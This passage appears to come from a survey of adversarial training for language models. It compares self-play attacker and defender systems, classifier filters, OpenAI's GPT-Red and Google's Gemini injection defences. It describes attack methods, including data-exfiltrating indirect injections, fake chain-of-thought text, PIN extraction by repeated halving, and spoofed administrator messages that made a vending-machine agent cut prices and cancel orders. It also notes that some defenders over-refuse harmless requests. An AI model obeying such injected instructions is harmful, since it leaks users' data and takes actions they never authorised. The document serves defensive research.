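Their method, RAISED, addresses both problems. The original model invents and solves tool-use tasks, then writes injections for them. Many of the tasks require following legitimate guidance from a tool. The defender then learns to match, at every token, the probabilities the original model gives on the clean input, whether the defender's own input is clean or attacked. With a Gemma model on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent and utility under attack rose from 64.0 to 80.5 per cent, while benign utility fell by one percentage point. SecAlign++, a preference-trained defence, was as robust but lost seven points. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so these results show only that a model can be robust to known attacks without losing much usefulness. The SecPO results are better evidence that this holds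 for adaptive attacks, since Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

### Hardening a separate filter

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules that describes harmful and permitted content. Language models turn the rules into synthetic training examples. Anthropic then adds variations of these examples, along with a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the output as the model generates it, so it can stop a reply partway through. The input classifier also blocks attempts to get around the output classifier. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules,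 generate new data and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor. The older output classifier judged each reply in isolation, which let through replies whose harm is clear only from the conversation, so the new classifier reads both together. Small classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to larger ones. The system also uses *linear probes*, very small classifiers that read the main model's own activations. With these changes, it uses one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the conversation-reading classifier on all traffic. It refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic, so false alarms make up at most that share. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That standard is meant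 for universal jailbreaks, which work on any question, so an attack that succeeded on seven questions would not have met it.

Filters are less suited to prompt injection than to jailbreaks, because the user still needs the rest of the email or web page that contains the injection. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues, the injection filter PromptGuard reduced one attack's success rate to 0.24 per cent, but the agent then completed only 16 per cent of the users' tasks, half as many as with no defence.

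Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their hardened GPT-5-Mini check each of the model's replies for violations of the instruction hierarchy. This filter reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent and slowed the progress of the attacker trained by reinforcement learning. On fixed tests, however, adding such safeguards to the hardened model brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability, and some safeguards reduced both robustness and capability.

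## Training attacker and defender against each other

Guo and colleagues' hardened GPT-5-Mini withstood most attacks when its training ended, but an attacker model that then trained against it kept improving. The natural next step is to train the defender on the attacks that model found, then train the attacker again. Methods that do this differ in how quickly the attacks adapt to changes in the defender.

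### Three training regimes

With a *fixed set* of attacks, the trainer collects adversarial inputs once and trains on them until the loss is low. Those inputs target the model they were collected on, and they fit the defender less well as it changes. A method such as WARDEN can give more weight to the attacks that still work, but it can't add new ones.

Training in *rounds* replaces the attacks at intervals. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as training an attacker model against the defender, training the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeating. An early example is MART, or multi-round automatic red-teaming (Ge and colleagues, 2023). In each round, an attacker model wrote prompts against the latest defender, and the defender learned from safe replies to them. Because each round's attacks target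 the defender as it stood when the round began, less of the search goes to weaknesses that earlier rounds have repaired.

*Self-play* updates both sides within one training run, so the attacks target a defender that is at most a few steps old. The difference between training in rounds and self-play is a matter of degree. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains its attacker for 200 steps at a time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) switches between the two models every 10 steps, and Paulus and colleagues update both on every batch.

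### The argument for targeted data

The case for making the attacks follow the defender rests on four premises:

1. Attacks on the current model expose failures that it currently has.
2. Training on those attacks removes the failures themselves, and not only the model's bad replies to those particular strings.
3. A failure that training has removed stays removed while the model trains on later attacks.
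4. The failures that remain become rarer, or cost more to find.

The argument depends on all four premises. If old failures came back, for example, a trainer could repair one after another and still have as many as at the start. The premises about current failures and lasting repairs can be examined within the training process, once it is clear what the two models are rewarded for.

### The game and its rewards

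Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a plain request so that a harmful request looks innocent or a harmless one looks dangerous. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. In each role it reasons before it writes, and the other role never sees that reasoning.

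A judge model then labels the exchange. The defender gains points for a harmless reply, for refusing a harmful request, and for answering a harmless one. The attacker receives the same number of points with the opposite sign, which makes this part of the game *zero-sum*. The harmless requests stop the defender from winning every time by refusing. Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request, and this reward is not zero-sum.

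Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and *deflect* harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. If a rewritten request makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has neither answered nor deflected well, so a zero-sum attacker wins even though the output helps nobody commit a crime. The attacker can then spend its training learning to cause gibberish.

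Their remedy is to swap the two goals, so the attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish earns little reward either way, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by rewarding the attacker only for replies that are on topic and either harmful or detailed.

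### What an equilibrium would guarantee

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues consider the game

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ o\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,o)\big],$$

where the attacker $\pi_A$ chooses a prompt $x$ and the defender $\pi_D$ replies with $o$. The reward $r$ is $-1$ for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal, and up to 1 for a reply that is both safe and useful. They prove that at equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt.

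To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to $-1$. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies were not in equilibrium.

This reasoning assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A language model samples its replies, so the reasoning shows only that its *average* reward on each prompt is at least 0. A model that gave a useful answer (reward 1) to a prompt 60 per cent of the time and a harmful one (reward $-1$) 40 per cent of the time would meet this condition, with an average reward of 0.2.

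*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter definition, the *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which requires the defender to have the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. If every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal, then every reply that this defender might sample is safe. This guarantee is stronger, but it follows almost directly from the definition, which assumes a defender with no weaknesses. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute such an equilibrium for a large language model. They approximate it by updating the two models in turn, training the defender only on prompts that the attacker writes.

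Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and that "safe" means safe according to the reward model. Their proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything. They say the theorem still applies when the defender is constrained not to refuse harmless requests, but that constraint rules out the defender the proof relies on. The proof then needs another safe fallback that still answers harmless requests, and assuming one exists is close to assuming the model that training is supposed to produce.

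Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each model can store a separate set of probabilities for every prompt. In that idealised case, the best defender is the same whatever the attacker does. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts and trains on a small sample of them, so the attacker's choice of prompts affects what the defender learns. The reason for training an attacker is therefore practical, and experiments are needed to show whether it works.

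### The main systems

Besides Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, four systems from 2026 train both attacker and defender. MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, uses a separate model for each. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns training with GRPO on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests.

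In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, then alternate between training the attacker and the defender. GPT-4.1 also scores the outputs on several criteria. AdvGRPO normalises each score separately before adding them up, because otherwise a score that varies little within a group would hardly affect the update.

*CHASE* (2026) also uses GRPO for both sides, and gives the attacker no templates to copy. The attacker's reward is the product of its parts, so a zero on any part makes the whole reward zero. This stops the attacker from gaining by drifting from the original request. After GRPO, the defender trains on a selection of its own good replies.

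TriPlay-RL adds a third player, a judge, to the attacker and defender. Tan and colleagues start all three from the same Qwen3 model and train them in turn. The defender receives $-1$ for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe reply that offers useful guidance. The judge learns to distinguish these three kinds of reply, using labels that several other models have voted on. It is trained because a fixed judge may become unreliable as the attacks and replies change.

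Four of the systems trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives each team's own figures before and after training, in per cent. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks. In the first three columns of figures, lower is better. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

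| System | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

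All four made the model more robust by their own measures, but their results are hard to compare because the teams used different judges and settings. Before this training, the same model's reported failure rate on HarmBench attacks ranged from 18.8 to 36.3 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answers more harmless requests than AdvGame's, but they took AdvGame's figure of 81.2 per cent from Paulus and colleagues, who measured only 82.4 per cent for the original model. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from the difference in measurement.

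Two other groups tested Self-RedTeam's released model and did not find the reported improvement on DAN. Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3 per cent both before and after training, while Wen and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent before and 32.3 per cent after. The released model may come from an earlier version of the work.

Attacks that are revised against the finished defender are a harder test. AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate on HarmBench from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent and TAP's from 48.8 to 10.0 per cent. GCG, which uses unreadable suffixes, still succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, but Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame only for readable attacks. MAGIC reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.4 to 25.3 per cent and TAP's from 63.8 to 35.6 per cent. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, still succeeded against MAGIC 54.7 per cent of the time.

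The increase in refusals of harmless requests varied with the model. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen, the share of disguised harmless requests that it answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. With MAGIC, the share of dangerous-sounding harmless requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered fell from 93.6 to 88.8 per cent. *CHASE* reports no false refusals on standard harmless queries, but its defender refuses too many requests for fiction and role-play, the framings that jailbreaks use most. The defender's average harmfulness score fell by 43.2 per cent across five kinds of attack that it had not trained on.

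Tan and colleagues' largest defender, with 14 billion parameters, failed on 31.5 per cent of JailbreakBench attacks before training and 4.6 per cent after ten iterations. Its scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. Training raised the 14B judge's accuracy on the team's own test set from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent, and the 4B judge's from 48.2 to 56.2 per cent. The 4B judge still mislabelled more than two replies in five, which makes its reward to the attacker and defender unreliable, and Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop can amplify such errors.

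### Do the attacks expose current failures?

A model has to learn to attack well. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on only 14 per cent of HarmBench requests. A Qwen2.5-7B attacker, using a single message each time, succeeded on 29 per cent before training against GPT-4.1 and on 69.5 per cent afterwards.

However, a strong attack need not be specific to its target. The 14B version of the single-message attacker succeeded on 79.5 per cent of requests against GPT-4.1 and on 61 to 68.5 per cent against three smaller models that it had never trained on. Much of what it learned therefore worked on language models in general. This supports the premise that such attacks expose real failures, but weakens the case for training the attacker specifically on the current defender.

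The premise can also fail because the attacker stops learning, as it does under GRPO when whole groups of attacks fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The attacker then stops finding the defender's remaining failures. Over three runs, the average failure rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1 per cent without a head start for the attacker and 21.8 per cent with one. The standard deviation without the head start was 16.9 points, so three runs are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

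Tan and colleagues have their attacker target several other models as well as the defender, so an attack that fails on the defender can still earn a reward. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a platform that tests attackers against separate filters. When a filter blocks an attack, the platform still generates and scores the target model's reply, without showing it to the user, and gives the attacker feedback on how strong the attack was. Both methods keep the attacker improving, but the feedback reflects what works on other models or on an unprotected one, and the current defence may be weakest against different attacks.

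### Do repaired failures stay repaired?

Training changes weights that the model uses for everything, so fixing one weakness can undo the fix for another, and the attacker and defender may end up in a cycle. As an invented example, suppose an email assistant can defend against instructions disguised as a colleague's note or as an automatic notice, but not both at once. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed.

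| | Attacker sends notes | Attacker sends notices |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against notes | 10 | 60 |
| Defender guards against notices | 60 | 10 |

If the attacker sends notes, the defender learns to guard against notes. The attacker then switches to notices, the defender learns to guard against those instead, and the attacker goes back to notes. A trainer who measures attack success after each defender update sees 10 per cent every time, although the defender is only alternating between the same two states.

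The game does have an equilibrium. If the defender guards against notes with probability $p$, notes succeed $60-50p$ per cent of the time and notices $10+50p$ per cent. These rates are equal at $p=0.5$, where either attack succeeds 35 per cent of the time and neither player can gain by changing strategy. An equilibrium guarantees safety only if the defender has a safe reply to every attack, and this defender does not.

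Real systems vary in how vulnerable they are to this problem. Tan and colleagues train the defender only on prompts from the latest attacker, so its training data includes nothing meant to preserve earlier repairs. The defender's failure rate fell overall but fluctuated between iterations, which could reflect forgetting or noisy measurement. Liu and colleagues leave half of the requests in their original wording, which should at least keep the model from forgetting how to handle plain requests.

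AdvGame's results suggest that instability between recent versions of the models matters a great deal. It trains on attacks and replies generated by copies of the two models whose weights are moving averages over recent updates. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest weights instead, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent. They suggest that the models had overfitted to each other's latest changes. Cycling would fit this explanation, but they did not test whether old attacks had started to work again.

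A more direct test is to save attackers from several stages of training and run them against defenders from other stages. Wen and colleagues did this with 320 HarmBench requests. They report that the attacker improved early, the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker's progress then slowed, which they interpret as the game approaching equilibrium. This is some evidence that repairs last through a training run. But an attacker that had stopped learning would produce the same pattern. The attackers also all came from one run, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

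### Shared or separate weights

Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles partly because it saves computation. They had to normalise each role's advantages separately so that a single model could learn from opposite rewards. Wen and colleagues object that the two goals pull the same weights in different directions. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender.

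In tests by Paulus and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame failed on 8.5 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks and Self-RedTeam on 41.1 per cent. AdvGame's separate weights may not explain the whole gap, because the systems also differ in their rewards, judge, learning algorithm and training compute. Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four GPUs (8 to 16 GPU-hours), while Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type (up to 768 GPU-hours).

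Paulus and colleagues describe a GRPO version of AdvGame as the closest to Self-RedTeam, with separate weights and the swapped rewards as the main changes. It failed on 22.3 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks, about half of Self-RedTeam's rate, but on HarmBench the two were close, at 14.9 and 16.8 per cent. Separate weights may account for some of AdvGame's advantage, but their effect can't be distinguished from that of the swapped rewards in this comparison.

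### The learning algorithm and the judge

The full version of AdvGame uses DPO on pairs that a judge has compared, instead of GRPO on individual scores. Paulus and colleagues found that GRPO was unstable and produced less safe defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained stably with GRPO in all of their variants. Their defender matched AdvGame's figures on HarmBench, but not on WildJailbreak or DAN. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better rewards and settings might improve GRPO.

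The way the judge evaluates replies may explain part of the difference between DPO and GRPO. In one experiment, Paulus and colleagues kept DPO but had the judge score each reply separately, then formed the pairs from those scores. Failures on HarmBench rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent, almost the same as with GRPO. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models exploit individual scores more easily than direct comparisons.

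Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker also underwent mode collapse, which they think may be why their defender remained weak against DAN.

### Co-training and a strong fixed attacker

To justify its extra complexity, co-training should produce a better defender than training against a strong attacker that never changes. Most comparisons use a weaker baseline. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, with ordinary conversations mixed into both kinds of training, the failure rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2 per cent after self-play and 50.5 per cent after training on the fixed set. This shows that having an attacker helps, but a fixed attacker model might have helped as much.

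Paulus and colleagues tested a fixed attacker, but they had trained it only to write in the correct format, not to beat the defender. Even so, the defender failed on 5.1 per cent of HarmBench attacks, compared with 4.7 per cent under full co-training. The gap was wider on WildJailbreak, where it failed on 16.6 per cent with the fixed attacker and 8.5 per cent under full co-training. On both tests, changing the judge's method or removing the moving average weakened the defender more than keeping the attacker fixed.

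Wen and colleagues come closest to making the right comparison, because their fixed attacker had already learned the 20 rewriting strategies. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. The last column is the length-adjusted share of ordinary requests on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Disguised harmless requests answered | Dangerous-sounding harmless requests answered | Answers preferred |
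|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Fixed, trained attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Base model as attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full co-training | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Full co-training produced the least robust of the four trained defenders on WildJailbreak, but that defender refused fewer harmless requests and gave better ordinary answers than the one trained against a fixed attacker. It may well be the better model to deploy, but these results don't support the claim that an attacker that keeps learning makes the defender harder to attack. A fair comparison would adjust both training methods until the defenders refused equally often. Dékany and colleagues' comparison of static and regenerated attacks in MixAT is better evidence that attacks should be updated as the defender changes,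 but it used gradient search rather than an attacker model that learns.

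## Adversarial training of deployed models

The self-play systems above trained small open models, and their experiments did not settle whether an attacker that keeps learning produces a more robust defender than a strong fixed attacker does. Developers of commercial models apply the same idea at a much larger scale. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, the attack-writing model built by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Google and Anthropic also train their deployed models on adversarial inputs. Most of the published figures are the developers' own measurements, and GPT-5.6 looks less robust in a comparison published by Anthropic than in OpenAI's tests.

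### What GPT-Red can see and do

In each task, GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. It has no access to the defender's weights, but it can run the defender a limited number of times. After a run it sometimes sees everything the defender wrote and did, and often the probability the defender gave to each token. With these probabilities, which most real attackers lack, GPT-Red can detect progress even when an attack fails. For example, if a new draft raises the probability of a harmful command from 0.001 to 0.05, the defender will probably still not run the command, but the draft is an improvement.

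GPT-Red works in a terminal, where it writes a draft attack to a file. It passes the file to the `defender_model` tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen point, runs the defender, and returns the result with feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits one attack.

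In one published example, a system prompt told the defender to classify a message by the first European car brand in it. GPT-Red labelled the first brand as a database record outside the message, and tried five versions of the label five times each. Four versions produced the wrong brand every time, and the fifth did so once. The defender's answer was arguably reasonable, because the system prompt did not define where the message began. In another example, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities. Halving them each time would identify a four-digit PIN in 14 questions without asking for the PIN directly.

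### The self-play loop

GPT-Red and its defenders start as models that already reason well. Each iteration of training then has seven steps:

1. The trainer draws a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the population.
2. The trainer chooses where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending an access key to an outside server.
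3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The trainer discards the test runs.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack is valid, and an invalid one earns zero.
5. The trainer inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. The trainer scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it completed the user's task.
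7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two scores in step 6 are usually not exact opposites, because a defender that abandons the task should earn nothing even though the attack also failed.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against a population of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. If these models have different weaknesses, an attacker that always sends the same attack will fail against some of them, so it does better by probing each defender before choosing an attack.

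GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training also included ordinary tasks to preserve abilities such as following instructions. The run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues give no absolute compute figure, but they call the run the largest documented safety training run.

### From ordinary tasks to attacks

A run of this size needs a very large number of tasks, most of which come from the data OpenAI already uses to teach its models useful skills. While the defender works on such a task, the trainer interrupts it and lets the attacker edit content such as an email body, a calendar entry, a web page or a file in a code repository. The defender's original task stays the same, so the tasks can be as varied and complex as in ordinary training. As OpenAI adds new kinds of work to its training data, it can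 convert those into attack environments too.

Some environments use images. If the agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, the attacker may redraw part of a web page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment. If the agent retrieves documents, the attacker may replace a picture. In one example, GPT-Red generated a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for stealing data.

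The direct prompt injections extend Guo and colleagues' IH-Challenge with more kinds of instructions and more languages. There are also conversations in which the attacker tries to get forbidden help, for instance by steering a debugging discussion towards malware over several turns.

### Controlled comparisons

In one of several smaller experiments on IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues had a frozen attacker model either write many independent attacks or use the `defender_model` tool to revise one attack repeatedly. For the same number of defender runs, revision succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of runs. Revision lets the attacker respond to what the defender did on the previous run.

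The researchers also trained copies of a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers. The first was a frozen model prompted to write attacks, the second was the same kind of model with the query tool, and the third learned through self-play. Training against the third attacker improved robustness fastest and produced the most robust defender.

This comparison favours a trained attacker over an untrained one, but like most of the earlier comparisons, it doesn't include an attacker that was trained and then kept fixed. The tests may also have favoured self-play. They measured robustness to direct injections, and four of the six test sets described in the paper consist entirely of attacks from trained attackers, so the self-play defender had probably trained on more attacks like them. One of the four contains edge cases that exploit ambiguous rules, such as the request for a Chinese reply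 when the system prompt bans pictograms.

A separate experiment gives a clearer reason to keep updating the defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but was less effective against others, and it was more prone to mode collapse.

To check whether the attacker forgot what it had learned, they saved attackers and defenders from different stages of a run and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every saved defender. If the two sides had been cycling through the same strategies, as in the example of notes and notices, some later attackers should have lost the ability to break older defenders. The early attackers did poorly, which is consistent with the defenders having kept their early repairs, but weak attackers are a poor test of this.

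The attacker's success rate also fell and recovered repeatedly during training, as the defender learned to resist each strategy and the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override the system prompt. Later it learned to write text that imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender continues from it as if it had reached those conclusions itself. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain-of-thought attack.

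In the last of these experiments, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Some of the attacks failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker learned to exploit weaknesses specific to its target. This strengthens the case for generating attacks against the particular model that needs protection, at least when the attacker has learned to probe its target. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, trained on a single target, found attacks that mostly worked on other models too.

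### GPT-Red compared with human red-teamers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks using scenarios from a public red-teaming competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The defender was GPT-5.1. In the blog post announcing GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues report that it found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human red-teamers.

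The paper cautions that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The competition did not test this ability, since its scenarios specified the setting and the goal in advance. GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of its lead over people. GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack without testing it, did about as well as the human red-teamers, and it did much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more of them.

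GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real agent with a message that used invented data to appear to come from an administrator.

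Another test involved ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones. Each attacker had three runs, so a single lucky search is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The robustness of GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6. It then used GPT-Red to generate a set of attacks and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Although GPT-Red was trained through self-play, GPT-5.6's adversarial training is therefore closer to training in rounds, with a stronger attacker for each new release.

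It is unclear when these rounds began. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that they had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, but in the blog post they write since GPT-5.3. Their tests in the competition scenarios start with GPT-5.3, so on either date every model tested had already received some of this training. The results show progress between releases, but there is no model without this training to serve as a baseline.

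To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist attacks beyond those it was trained on, they ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender model, then trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of work, such as web search, and all the agentic coding tasks. In the table of main results, robustness is the defender's average success rate, and attack success is the average over attempts.

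| Test | Measure | Result for GPT-5.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, and held-out datasets and domains | Robustness | Just over 50 to 89 |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Attack success | Below 4 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Attack success | 0.05 |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Robustness | 95.9 |

GPT-5.1's robustness to fake chain-of-thought attacks was 5.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 withstood every human-written attack from the competition. The improvement on the stronger half of the attacks is good evidence that some robustness carried over from weaker attacks to stronger ones, although the same attacker wrote both.

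The results vary so much partly because of how the researchers selected the attacks. The stronger half contains attacks that had already worked well, whereas the competition test averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones. Fake chain-of-thought attacks are also direct injections, yet GPT-5.6 failed on about 4 per cent of them, roughly 80 times the average rate for direct injections. A defender can have a very low average failure rate and still be vulnerable to particular kinds of attack. Some apparent failures may also be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that noisy labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100 per cent.

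TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates for indirect injection attacks, taken from an August update to GPT-5.6's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests). The rates were 3.77 per cent for Sol, the most capable of the three variants, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna. These are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that somebody will compromise a working product. In the competition scenarios, OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards it has in use, which would make it easier to attack. But GPT-Red's attempts may not resemble those of real attackers.

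Wallace and colleagues also report in the blog post that the model kept its normal capabilities and did not gain its robustness by refusing legitimate requests. The post gives no figures for either claim. All of these results come from the company that trained both the attacker and the defender.

### Jailbreaks

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images. A test of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, suggests why multi-turn training matters. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked the model, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent in multi-turn conversations. Going by the dates in the paper, GPT-5.2 was the first model to receive attacks from an early version of GPT-Red, but Wallace and colleagues do not say how many of those attacks were jailbreaks.

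For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used automated red-teaming to search for universal jailbreaks and improve the safeguards around the model. These safeguards include classifiers that read the model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself.

In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, while also refusing fewer harmless ones. Greater caution alone would not explain both changes. OpenAI added that observing no failures in those tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected its alignment section six days later.

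### Google's account of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5. Their attacker plants text $x$ in an email or document that the model will retrieve. The aim is to make the model call a function that sends the user's private data $d$, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the data nor the conversation $u$, so the text has to work for many users:

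$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A\big(M(u,d,x),\,d\big)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, and $A$ is 1 if its output contains the right function call with the right data, and 0 otherwise. Since the attacker cannot average over real users, it searches for text that works on a sample of invented conversations. This search produced highly successful text against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 for less than ten dollars. GPT-Red, by contrast, can write a different attack for each task.

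The researchers built the training data in three steps. They began with varied invented conversations involving different tools and private data. They then ran three searches for attacks and used the results to generate thousands more. The searches were TAP; Beam Search, which adds tokens to the text; and Actor Critic, which revises the text according to a score for how close it came to success. Finally, they produced a safe reply to each successful attack by warning the model in the prompt not to expose private information. They kept only replies in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.

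Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these replies without the warning, using supervised fine-tuning, and also trained it with reinforcement learning. The data included the email function but not the calendar function, so attacks through the calendar tested whether the training generalized to a new tool. Each model faced a new search for attacks, and the table gives the percentage of test cases in which the best attack succeeded.

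| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent, a reduction of 47 percentage points (not 47 per cent, as Shi and colleagues write). Almost all attacks with odd strings of tokens stopped working, but fluent attacks often still succeeded. Actor Critic's success rate fell further for the calendar than for email, so TAP's success through the calendar may not mean that the training failed to transfer to new tools.

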